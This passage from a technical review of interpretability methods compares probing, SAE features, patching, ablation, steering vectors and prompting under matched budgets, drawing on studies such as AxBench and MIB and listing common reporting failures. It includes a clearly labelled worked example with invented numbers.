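$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

Here $x$ stands for the activations, $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ for the probe trained on the first $t_i$ labels.

Suppose there are eight labels with four possible values, sent in blocks of two, two and four. The first block takes 4 bits. In layer A, the probe trained on two labels gives each correct answer a probability of 0.5, and the one trained on four gives 0.9. The total is 4 + 2 + 0.6 = 6.6 bits. In layer B, the probe trained on two labels gives each correct answer a probability of only 0.25, the same as chance, and the one trained on four gives 0.9. The total is 4 + 4 + 0.6 = 8.6 bits. The final probes are equally good, so layer B's longer code reflects the extra labels its probe needed.

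The variational code charges for the probe's weights instead:

$$L_{\text{var}} = D_{\text{KL}}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Both sides agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The KL term is the description length of the weights, so a complex probe has to predict the labels well enough to make up for its longer description.

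Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 holds word embeddings, which ignore context. The code lengths below are variational, in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | −2.6 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 5.6 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 7.9 | 103 | 612 |

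In layer 1, the two accuracies are less than 6 points apart, but the code for the control task is more than five times as long as the code for the real task. Training with this coding method also removes unneeded units, leaving 55 and 35 in the hidden layers for the real task and 272 and 260 for the control.

Layer 2 ranks above layer 1 on selectivity, but layer 1 ranks first on code length. Code length seems the better guide here, because layer 2's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower accuracy on the control task, which doesn't make the real tags any easier to read.

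The main objection is that the result depends on the prior. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pareto Probing* that a researcher can choose a prior that favours almost any probe. Voita and Titov's rankings held for ten probe sizes, but this doesn't test other priors. The online code provides better evidence because it has no explicit prior over weights and gave similar results (96 kilobits for layer 1 and 115 for layer 2), but it still depends on the agreed design and training procedure. Description length includes the label and capacity budgets in the score, and these choices determine how much each budget counts.

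The method remains in use, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* keeps accuracy and complexity separate and plots one against the other. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. For a linear probe with weight matrix $W$, one measure of complexity is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values $\sigma_i$. Training then minimises

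$$-\sum_i \log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*, \qquad \lVert W \rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(W)$$

where $h_i$ is an activation and $t_i$ its label. Varying $\lambda$ produces probes along the whole curve. For probes of any type, the researchers instead shuffle the labels and measure how accurately the probe can memorise them.

Control accuracy can serve as a rough measure of complexity for Hewitt and Liang's four probes. By this measure, the 10-unit probe has no advantage over the full linear probe, which is equally accurate and memorises less. Among the other three probes, higher accuracy comes with more memorisation, so none is better than another on both.

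Pimentel and colleagues summarise each curve by the area under it, which is finite only if complexity has a maximum. They recommend publishing the curves as well. The choice of complexity measure also affects the result. For example, if every activation doubles in size, a linear probe can make the same predictions with weights half as large, which halves its nuclear norm. Comparing models by this norm therefore requires activations on a common scale.

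Requiring simple probes led to the absurd result that one-hot encodings, which only identify the word, beat BERT on part-of-speech tagging. Pimentel and colleagues blame the task, since knowing the word is nearly enough to solve it. Representations that use context did much better when the task was to work out the grammatical structure of a whole sentence.

### Do SAE features make better probes?

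In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs make probes more accurate. SAEs have already separated activations into features, so a probe might need fewer labels to find the relevant ones. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them.

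The study used 113 yes-or-no datasets, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. In the main experiments, every probe read the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and was trained on up to 1,024 examples. The baselines, each with ten settings, were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network.

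For each dataset, they chose the baseline probe with the best validation AUC and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the candidates. The difference between the two test AUCs shows what SAEs add for someone who already has the baselines.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried conditions in which they expected SAEs to help more:

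| Condition | What they varied | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce labels | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | no gain from SAEs |
| Class imbalance | 19 ratios, from 5% to 95% positive | no gain from SAEs |
| Noisy labels | 11 levels, from 0 to 50% of labels flipped | logistic regression better |
| Shifted test data | 8 datasets with changes such as translation | logistic regression better |

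The last two rows compare logistic regression with a single SAE probe, because validation scores were no longer reliable for choosing between methods. In one example of SAE probes failing on shifted data, a feature for living rooms detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase.

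The budgets weren't exactly equal, but most differences favoured the SAEs. Adding SAE probes meant trying more candidates, and the comparison didn't count the compute used to train the SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues also acknowledge that they used test scores to decide which SAEs and how many features to use. But they chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, and SAE probes might have done better at another layer. Extra candidates can also hurt test performance, because a worse probe may be selected after scoring well on validation data by luck. This can't explain the whole result, since the best SAE probe also lost to logistic regression when their test scores were compared directly.

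### Apparent gains from unequal access

Bricken and colleagues had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed baselines. They used one dataset, and their probes read every token by taking each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a random sample of their datasets:

| SAE probe reads | Baseline reads | SAE wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
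| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last or all, chosen by validation | Last or all, chosen by validation | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent wins disappeared once the baselines could also read every token. The win counts are small. The paper reports a sample size of 60, which doesn't fit these percentages, but 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 would match them exactly.

The stronger baseline learns which tokens to read. If $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, its score is

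$$\sum_t a_t \, (x_t \cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t \cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s \cdot q}}$$

where the vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets and $v$ reads the property. Bricken and colleagues had also let their baseline read all tokens, but it took the highest value of each entry in the activation. Single entries rarely have a clear meaning, and this way of combining tokens worked badly in the later tests. Equal access is therefore a fair condition only if the baseline has a sensible way to use it.

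SAEs also seemed useful for finding faults in two datasets, but logistic regression revealed the same faults. One SAE feature appeared to detect ungrammatical sentences labelled grammatical in a standard dataset. Another responded to punctuation, which led the researchers to notice that AI-written texts in a second dataset tended to end with a full stop.

The SAE feature's one remaining advantage was that it was more accurate than logistic regression on the sentences that the grammar dataset had mislabelled, according to a majority vote of three language models. The two were about equally accurate over all the relabelled sentences, so the feature must have been less accurate on those the dataset had labelled correctly.

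The main results were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, and newer SAE designs brought no statistically significant improvement. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that more work on SAE probes might make them competitive, but argue that baselines should get as much effort.

### Supervision in MIB's causal variable track

Besides circuits, MIB tests how well methods find the part of an activation that holds a particular variable. In two-digit addition, the variable might be whether to carry a one, as in 17 + 25 but not 30 + 47. If a researcher copies the right features from the activation for 30 + 47 into the one for 17 + 25, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

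Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to swap. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, learns new directions in the activation that make the swaps succeed. Three other methods start with existing features, namely neurons (the activation's individual entries), principal components or SAE features, and learn a mask that selects among them. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. These are average scores over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

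| Method | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Answer letter, Gemma-2 | City's continent, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 74 (84) | 88 (94) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 69 (82) | 82 (99) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 72 (83) | 78 (98) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 55 (67) | 70 (89) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 47 (72) | 63 (100) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

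The first two columns come from multiple-choice science questions. DAS has the highest average in all four columns, and SAE features do no better overall than neurons.

The best-layer scores for the answer letter show why access matters. Swapping the whole activation scores 100% because the activation at the last token of the last layer determines the output. This score gives no information about where the model represents the letter before that point. Averaging scores over layers gives this result much less weight.

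Mueller and colleagues find DAS's lead unsurprising because only DAS learns its features with supervision, and they treat it as an upper reference point for the other methods. However, every method except the whole-activation swap uses labelled examples. DAS uses the labels to learn its directions, while the masking methods use them only to select from a fixed set of features. For the answer position in Llama, DAS learns 16 directions of 4,096 numbers each, or 65,536 numbers in total, while the neuron mask makes 4,096 choices. But DAS can swap only those 16 directions, whereas the masks can select many features without penalty. The comparison between DAS and SAEs is therefore mostly about how much each method can learn from labels, and the size of the swap isn't matched either.

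Comparing SAE features with neurons is closer to a comparison of methods, since both use the same labelled examples and masking procedure. It is still flawed, because SAEs don't reconstruct activations perfectly and MIB leaves the part they miss at its original value. A mask that selects every SAE feature therefore can't swap the whole activation, while a mask that selects every neuron can. This may explain some of the SAEs' disadvantage, particularly on the answer letter, where swapping the whole activation works so well in the best layer. Mueller and colleagues also didn't tune any of the methods exhaustively.

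DAS doesn't seem to need thousands of labels to outperform the other methods. On a simpler multiple-choice task with at most a few hundred training examples, it averaged 95% for the answer letter in Gemma-2, compared with 84% for neurons, 73% for SAE features and 57% for principal components. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the small dataset made the principal components unreliable. The SAEs were pretrained on far more text, so even the methods that learn features without labels had very different amounts of data.

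## Comparing methods of different kinds on one task

Ranking a probe against a steering vector is harder than ranking two probes or two steering vectors. Suppose a researcher gives patching, ablation, probing and steering 1,000 model passes each on the Mary-and-John task. Patching one head closes 30% of the gap between the two prompts, ablating it lowers the logit difference by 0.2, a probe finds the position of the repeated name with 95% accuracy, and a steering vector changes the answer on 60% of sentences. Even with equal compute, these results can't be ranked because each measures something different.

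### Choosing a common outcome

To compare methods fairly, researchers need to use each one to produce the same outcome, such as a specific change in the model's behaviour on held-out inputs. On the Mary-and-John task, the change could be that the model names the giver instead of the recipient. Each method's result must therefore be turned into an intervention. For a probe, this means adding its weight vector to the activations.

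Held-out inputs matter especially for patching. In the usual experiment, every prompt has a partner with the desired answer, and copying the partner's whole final activation always produces that answer. A new prompt has no partner, so the saved activation has to come from a prompt the researcher chose beforehand.

Every method must also be able to make the requested change. Ablation, which removes components, may stop a model from mentioning coffee but is unlikely to make it start.

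Comparing methods by how many of a model's answers they change tests only their interventions. A probe that scores poorly may still be the best detector of the property, and a patching experiment that shows which head copies the name is no less informative if a steering vector changes more answers.

### Editing with SAEs, lenses and probes

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares four methods for reading activations: SAEs, linear probes, the logit lens and the tuned lens. The logit lens applies the model's final step to an activation from a middle layer, which gives every possible next token a score. The tuned lens applies a learned linear transformation first.

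To turn these methods into interventions, Bhalla and colleagues treated them as pairs of an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(xD), \qquad \hat{x} = zD^{-1}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $D$ contains one direction for each feature, $z$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\sigma$ is a function such as ReLU, which the lenses omit. The researcher changes one entry of $z$, decodes the result into a new activation $\hat{x}'$, and runs the rest of the model on it. For the logit lens, each feature is a token, so the researcher can raise the entry for "coffee".

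SAEs already have a decoder. For the lenses, Bhalla and colleagues used a pseudo-inverse as the decoder, which is the closest substitute when a matrix has no exact inverse. For probes, they used no decoder and instead added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to $x$.

A strength setting of 2 means something different for each method, so they measured strength by how far the activation moved, as a share of its original length:

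$$\frac{\lVert \hat{x}' - x \rVert}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Measuring edits by how far they move the activation puts the methods on one scale, but it also counts unintended movement. Encoding and decoding an activation without any edit moved it by 0.38 with the SAE on Gemma-2-2B, by 0.52 with the logit lens on the same model, and by 1.64 with the SAE on GPT-2 small. Steering vectors have no such reconstruction error. If an SAE's error of 0.38 is perpendicular to a deliberate edit of 0.30, the total is 0.48, and the SAE would be compared with a steering vector that moves the activation by the full 0.48 in its intended direction. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) avoids this problem by adding the reconstruction error back after the edit.

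The main test used ten topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts. An intervention succeeded if the topic word appeared in the next 30 tokens. Text that only repeated the word, such as "Yoga Yoga Yoga", would pass, so Llama-3.1-8B also rated each text for coherence, including its relevance to the prompt. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text. Bhalla and colleagues also tried perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, but repetitive text scored well because it is easy to predict.

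The two added baselines were a steering vector built from 200 pairs of sentences and a prompt that told the model to talk about the topic.

The lenses generally had the highest success rate at a given edit distance, although they didn't beat ReFT-r1, a trained method described below, on Gemma-2-2B. SAEs, probes and steering vectors needed much larger edits. But small edits with the lenses also damaged coherence the most, so equal distance was a poor basis for choosing a method.

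Plotting coherence against success makes it unnecessary to match distance. When coherence stayed within one point of normal, the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60%. SAEs, probes and steering vectors had worse trade-offs between coherence and success, and prompting did better than all the interpretability methods.

Defining success as producing a particular word favored the lenses, because the logit lens has a feature for every word in the model's vocabulary. It had no feature for writing in French, so it couldn't be used in a later test of that request, where prompting easily outperformed the other methods.

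The probes detected all ten topics with 100% accuracy but were weak at getting the model to produce them. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the probes had learned accidental patterns in the training sentences. They left out activation patching, citing earlier doubts about its usefulness for editing models, so the study doesn't show how patching would have done under the same rules.

### AxBench: 500 concepts, detected and produced

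*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested more methods on many more concepts. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes automatically written labels for SAE features.

For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that express it. Another 72 responses, without the concept, came from the model to be steered. The main competitors were:

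- **Prompting:** a language model writes an instruction to include the concept, and the researcher puts it before the user's request.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on the 72 responses that express the concept. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, LoRA trains small matrices added to them, and LoReFT trains small edits to the activations.
- **DiffMean:** a steering vector of the usual kind, from examples with and without the concept.
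- **Linear probe:** the probe's weight vector, used for steering.
- **ReFT-r1:** a single direction, trained both to detect the concept and to produce it. Wu and colleagues introduced this method.
- **SAE:** the feature whose label supplied the concept. A variant, SAE-A, instead uses the 144 examples to pick the feature that best detects it.

To test steering, Wu and colleagues drew ten ordinary instructions per concept. They tried 14 strengths for each vector, chose the best one for that concept on five of the instructions, and scored it on the other five. A judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept ($c$), for relevance to the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

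$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

The combined score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a vector that fills the response with the concept but ruins the text can't get a high score.

The table gives AUC for detecting the concept in text, averaged over all four layers, and the steering score averaged over each model's two layers:

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
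|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | – | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | – | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| DiffMean | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE-A | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting and LoReFT score about the same on the smaller model, but prompting scores much higher on the larger one. The score for full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts, so the method's exact rank is uncertain.

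DiffMean and the linear probe give the clearest evidence that a same-budget result for detection doesn't carry over to steering. Both used the same 144 examples, produced one vector of the same size and had 14 steering strengths to choose from. They detected concepts equally well, but DiffMean scored more than twice as high at steering the model to produce them. Similarly, the labels given to SAE-A greatly improved its detection but didn't improve its steering.

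### The budgets AxBench matched

Wu and colleagues equalized several budgets among the vector methods, but fewer between those methods and the rest:

| Budget | Matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 144 examples for DiffMean, the probe, ReFT-r1 and SAE-A | 72 for fine-tuning, none for prompting or the plain SAE |
| Tuning trials | 14 strengths for every vector | one setting for prompting and fine-tuning |
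| Capacity | one direction per concept for the vector methods | every weight in full fine-tuning |
| Compute | – | the SAEs' training on far more text |
| Strength | – | each vector at its own best strength |

It is reasonable to set each method's strength separately here, rather than force equal KL, because each method loses points for damage to relevance or fluency. This works only for the kinds of damage that the judge scores.

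Wu and colleagues put the cost of labels at under $0.00006 per example, or less than one cent for all 144. An SAE's ability to work without labels is therefore a small advantage when the concept is known in advance, though it may be a large one for finding concepts nobody has thought of.

The vectors were tried at 14 strengths and prompting at a single setting, so best-of-$n$ tuning favoured the vectors and can't explain prompting's lead. But the model's developers had trained it to follow instructions, which helps prompting, and Jørgensen and Hansen point out that this can make the comparison seem unfair.

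Whether to count this training in the budget depends on the question, as it does for SAE training. A developer choosing how to control an existing chatbot can leave it out, since the training is already done, but it should be counted in a comparison of ways to control models in general. Bhalla and colleagues couldn't use their prompting baseline on GPT-2 small, which had no such training.

The description of the target was also more reliable for prompting, because the prompt writer and the judge both worked from the concept's label. An SAE feature may not match its label. For example, Bhalla and colleagues found a feature labelled as coffee that sometimes responded to beans. A low SAE score can therefore come from bad labelling or weak steering, and Wu and colleagues accept that labelling explains part of the result.

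### Later attempts to close the gap

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were active on posts with a particular tag and rarely elsewhere, and kept the best 50 feature-tag pairs from each site. They tested each pair at 20 strengths on 20 instructions. On several sites, the SAE features scored about as high as LoRA had in AxBench.

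Jørgensen and Hansen tuned each feature's strength separately, which they present as a change from AxBench, although Wu and colleagues also chose a strength for every concept. The two studies differ in the size of the search. With four-way cross-validation, Jørgensen and Hansen based each choice on 300 responses, compared with 70 in AxBench.

A bigger problem is that the SAEs and LoRA were tested on different concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen selected tags for which the SAE had a well-matched feature, but took the LoRA score from the original benchmark. When they reran prompting on the new tags, its score rose too, and it still beat the SAEs. The rise suggests that the new concepts were easier, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

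One control does support their selection method. The selected features steered better than random features even when both sets kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so simpler labels can't fully explain the improvement.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) also trained vectors, but used preferences between responses instead of imitation of good ones. This significantly narrowed the gap with prompting on four sizes of Gemma. When the task was to suppress a concept, the vectors also withstood attacks in the user's prompt that defeated instruction-based defences. So prompting's lead depends on the task and on whether someone is trying to get around the instruction.

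### Side effects as a budget

Researchers can also set a budget for side effects, meaning unintended changes in behaviour. They decide how much deterioration is acceptable, then compare how much each method achieves within that limit. AxBench's score includes only two side effects, lost relevance and lost fluency, so a vector would not score lower for making the model worse at arithmetic or easier to misuse.

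Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, measured eleven side effects of 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Besides relevance and fluency, they tested language understanding, general knowledge, maths, exact instruction-following, truthfulness, two forms of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. They averaged the results into a composite:

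$$S = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{\text{deterioration on test } j}{\text{range of test } j}$$

They plotted this composite at every strength against the gain in concept expression on AxBench's 0-to-2 scale. Larger gains generally came with more side effects. The strongest method, A-PSR, learns to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised concept expression by 1.30, with a composite of 0.12.

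A-PSR beat prompting on AxBench's own overall score, but neither method was better overall once eleven side effects were counted. Every activation steering method that had more effect than prompting also had a higher composite side-effect score, so none dominated prompting. Prompting didn't dominate A-PSR either, because A-PSR had more effect. Someone with a strict limit on side effects would choose prompting, while someone who needs the concept in almost every response might accept the damage from A-PSR.

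Prompting's result is again stronger because it had only one setting, while the adjustable methods together had about 250, any of which could have beaten it. However, the methods didn't act on the same number of layers. Most vectors acted only on layer 20, LoRA and LoReFT on four layers, and A-PSR on every layer. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, the single-layer version of A-PSR raised concept expression by 0.78 and reduced fluency by 0.38, compared with 1.31 and 0.07 for the all-layer version. Much of A-PSR's lead over other vectors could therefore come from acting on more layers.

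Averaging side effects can hide how severe they are. A composite of 0.12 could mean that all eleven tests got worse by 12% of their range, or that two got worse by 66% and nine didn't change. Improvements also cancel losses. For example, a model that produces gibberish gives no useful help with harmful requests, which could count as a gain in safety and hide part of the damage.

Dividing by the range doesn't make the tests equally important. A model that scores 70% on four-option knowledge questions can lose only about 45 points before it reaches chance, whereas its fluency score can fall to zero. The composite also counts social bias twice and instruction-following in two forms.

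Yang and colleagues tested the equal weighting by drawing a million random sets of weights. When all sets of weights were equally likely, 99.8% of draws for the smaller model and 99.9% for the larger had no other method that dominated prompting. These figures fell to 88.6% and 92.1% when most of the weight fell on a few tests. The result is robust for people who care about all eleven side effects, but less so for those who care about one or two.

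Setting a separate limit for each side effect avoids having to average them. A company might allow its chatbot's maths score to fall by up to 2 points but allow no increase in compliance with harmful requests. It would then compare methods only at settings that meet every limit, and choose the one with the largest intended effect. Choosing the limits still takes judgement, but small gains on some tests can't offset a large loss on another.

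Side effects can also grow on inputs unlike those used for tuning. Yang and colleagues chose one strength for each method using English prompts, then tested it in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of the results for Gemma-2-2B, with relevance also on a scale from 0 to 2:

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Overall gain kept |
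|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

DiffMean produced the concept about as often in the other languages as in English, but its responses there were much less relevant to the question. This difference would not have shown up in a held-out set with only English prompts.

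### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a chatbot opens 40% of its replies by praising the user's question, and its developer wants to stop this. The developer could try any of the four methods, or prompting. The model has 1,024 attention heads, and each activation vector has 4,096 numbers.

Patching and ablation both start from ten pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair leads to praise and the other doesn't. The developer replaces each head's output in turn and measures the change in the probability that the response opens with "Great". On new questions, patching inserts values saved from one of the ten prompts that don't lead to praise, and ablation inserts the average of the values from all ten. Each search takes 10,260 passes.

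The developer fits the probe and the steering vector on 1,000 labelled examples each, using one pass per example. They then subtract the probe's weight vector or the steering vector from the activations. For prompting, the developer writes five versions of an instruction not to praise the question.

Each trial takes 100 passes: 50 replies to check for praise and 50 unrelated prompts to measure the change in output. A generated reply counts as one pass, because generating it takes about as much computation as reading it. The last column gives the result on 1,000 held-out questions. **All the numbers are invented.**

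| Method | Passes | Labels | Trained parameters | Trials | Output change (KL) | Replies with praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching | 10,760 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0.04 | 24% |
| Ablation | 10,760 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0.09 | 21% |
| Probe direction | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,097 | 20 | 0.10 | 17% |
| Steering vector | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 20 | 0.10 | 12% |
| Prompting | 500 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.06 | 10% |

The table supports some comparisons and not others:

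| Pair | Fair ranking? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Steering and probe | yes | Every budget is equal except for one parameter, and the 5-point lead is about three standard errors. |
| Prompting and steering | yes, on cost | Prompting uses less of everything. Its 2-point lead may be chance, but it is at least a cheaper way to get a similar result. |
| Prompting and probe, prompting and ablation | yes | Prompting uses no more of any budget and leaves much less praise. |
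| Prompting and patching | only with a judgement | Prompting leaves much less praise but changes unrelated output slightly more. |
| Patching and ablation | not yet | The resources are equal, but ablation changes unrelated output more than twice as much, and its 3-point lead may be chance. |
| Patching or ablation against steering or the probe | no | The vectors had 50 times as many labels and four times as many trials, while the head searches had over three times as many passes. |

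The comparison between steering and the probe is fair only as a test of which direction better removes praise. The probe might still be better at detecting praise. The verdicts for prompting don't count the chatbot's training to follow instructions or the extra tokens the model must process in every conversation.

A smaller steering experiment could make the last comparison in the table fairer. With the same 20 labelled prompts and five trials, steering would take 520 passes, and the developer could limit its change to the output to 0.04, the same as patching. If steering still reduced praise to clearly below 24% of replies, its only remaining advantage over patching in the table would be the 4,096 numbers it fits to the labels.

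## Reporting failures and how to avoid them

The invented table for the praise experiment listed every budget, so a reader could see which comparisons were fair. A published comparison may leave out some of those columns, and then the reader can't separate the method from its budget. The earlier sections suggest seven ways in which this happens:

| Failure | Symptom in a paper | Check |
|---|---|---|
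| Cost left out | a compute figure for making the intervention, but none for tuning or training | multiply settings by prompts and passes, and compare with the stated total |
| Untuned baseline | a search grid for the new method and default settings for the baseline | count the settings tried for each method, and see whether the baseline's best one is at the edge of its range |
| Copied baseline score | a score identical to one in an earlier paper with other prompts, models or software | rerun one copied result in the new setup |
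| Single operating point | one layer, strength or circuit size, with no reason given | score the neighbouring settings or plot the curve |
| Unmatched realised values | equal settings, with no measurement of what they produced | measure vector length, KL, edges kept or tokens changed |
| Dropped inputs | an average with no number of cases, or different numbers in different rows | count attempted and scored cases, and bound the average with the failures included |
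| Mixed hardware | times in seconds from different machines, or with no GPU named | time both methods on one machine and count model passes |

An experiment may be sound even when the paper has these reporting failures. For example, researchers may have tuned a baseline carefully, but readers can't know that if they don't report it.

### Costs left out

IDEEA is a steering method that computes several vectors for each attention head and picks one to suit each input. *IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the compute needed to build the intervention separately from the compute used for experiments. Collecting the activations takes 5 minutes of GPU time, and turning them into vectors takes under 30 minutes on a CPU for each number of clusters. Reproducing the reported sweeps takes about 1,200 GPU-hours, mostly to generate answers for scoring.

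The first figure applies to anyone who copies the published settings. Tuning the method for a new task adds about half an hour of GPU time per setting. The search for one version of IDEEA covers 45 settings, which takes about 22.5 hours for each model.

Including evaluation time also changes the comparison with fine-tuning, which takes 20 GPU-minutes per setting according to Wang and colleagues. With 45 settings each, preparation takes 5 minutes for IDEEA and 15 hours for fine-tuning, a 180-fold difference. Adding 22.5 hours of evaluation to both gives about 22.6 and 37.5 hours, less than a twofold difference. The paper states that its compute table leaves out evaluation because it is the same for both methods, so a reader can add it back.

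They also disclose that they didn't systematically log exploratory runs. Repeating the experiments would therefore take 1,200 hours, but developing the method took more. Readers can't tell how many designs they tried and dropped, and that number affects the result as well as the hours, because the best of many attempts tends to score higher than the best of a few.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) disclose a different gap in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They give Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 letters, a mix of Bs and Cs, and measure how the proportion shifts the model's preference between two answer words. Their method, BUC, looks for a small set of heads that carries this shift. Ablating a good set should remove the shift, and patching it should reproduce the shift. BUC's score averages how well the set does on these two tests.

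At eight heads, BUC scored 0.006 to 0.039 higher than a baseline that ranks heads by their direct contribution to the logit difference. A perfect score is 1. Only the largest gain, for letters in random order, has a confidence interval (0.015 to 0.065), because the other three letter orders each produce a single prompt.

The search settings imply that BUC needs far more compute than the baseline. BUC tests each of 192 heads on its own and keeps the best 48. It then adds one head at a time, trying every remaining candidate at each step, which takes another 48 + 47 + … + 41 = 356 tests. Each of the 548 tests ablates and patches on 48 prompts with each proportion, which takes 192 passes. The search therefore takes about 105,000 passes for the random letter order, while the baseline can work from the 96 unmodified runs.

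Li and colleagues state that they matched the number of heads but not the computation used for search, that their timings exclude the time spent on shared selection steps, and that BUC differs from the baselines in both its objective and its search procedure. The comparison therefore shows that BUC's sets score slightly better for their size, but not that BUC needs less computation. It also doesn't show that adding heads step by step helps, because the baselines weren't optimized for the score used to evaluate them.

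They suggest a control that ranks single heads by BUC's own score and takes the top eight from the same pool, which would separate the two explanations. This would need only one more evaluation for each set size, because BUC's screening stage already measures those scores.

### Untuned and copied baselines

Wang and colleagues tuned every baseline in their main test, which measures whether answers are both truthful and informative. The number of settings varied a lot, however. On Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, their grids contain:

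| Method | What it does | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| ITI | adds one fixed vector at each selected head | 9 |
| SEA | projects activations towards desired examples | 36 |
| IDEEA, each version | picks a vector for each input | 45 |
| CAA | adds one vector in one layer | 128 |

IDEEA has five times as many settings as ITI because it also varies the number of clusters, from two to six. The extra trials alone could raise its best score, but one of the paper's plots shows the best score for each number of clusters separately, so each is the best of nine settings, as for ITI. In this matched comparison on Llama-2-7B, both versions of IDEEA beat ITI at every number of clusters. However, ITI is a weak baseline on this model. It scored 0.509, below the unsteered model's 0.567, while SEA scored 0.873 and beat both versions of IDEEA.

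Wang and colleagues also report scores with and without cross-validation, which chooses settings on one part of the data and scores them on another. The scores differ by 0.007 on average and by at most 0.038, so settings that did well by chance explain little of the ranking. As with the two identical steering methods, cross-validation can't remove a real advantage gained from a wider search.

The chosen settings suggest that the search range for one baseline, SAE features, was too narrow. The researchers tried strengths 1, 2 and 3 on the three models with public SAEs. The best strength was always 1, the lowest value tried, and every score was below the unsteered model's, by 16% on average. At strength 0 the model is unchanged, so strengths between 0 and 1 would probably have lowered the scores less. The result is good evidence against these features at the strengths tested, but weak evidence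 against SAE steering in general. Some of the best settings for ITI and IDEEA are also at the edge of their ranges, so a wider search might have improved these methods too.

Copying a published baseline score avoids tuning the baseline, but is only valid if the score would hold in the new setup. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this assumption when they reproduced the work on truth directions. Their steering effects were within 0.03 of the published ones, but their probe accuracies differed by up to 10.53 percentage points across 24 pairs of values. A new probe that beat a copied score by 5 points could therefore lose to the same baseline if it were rerun.

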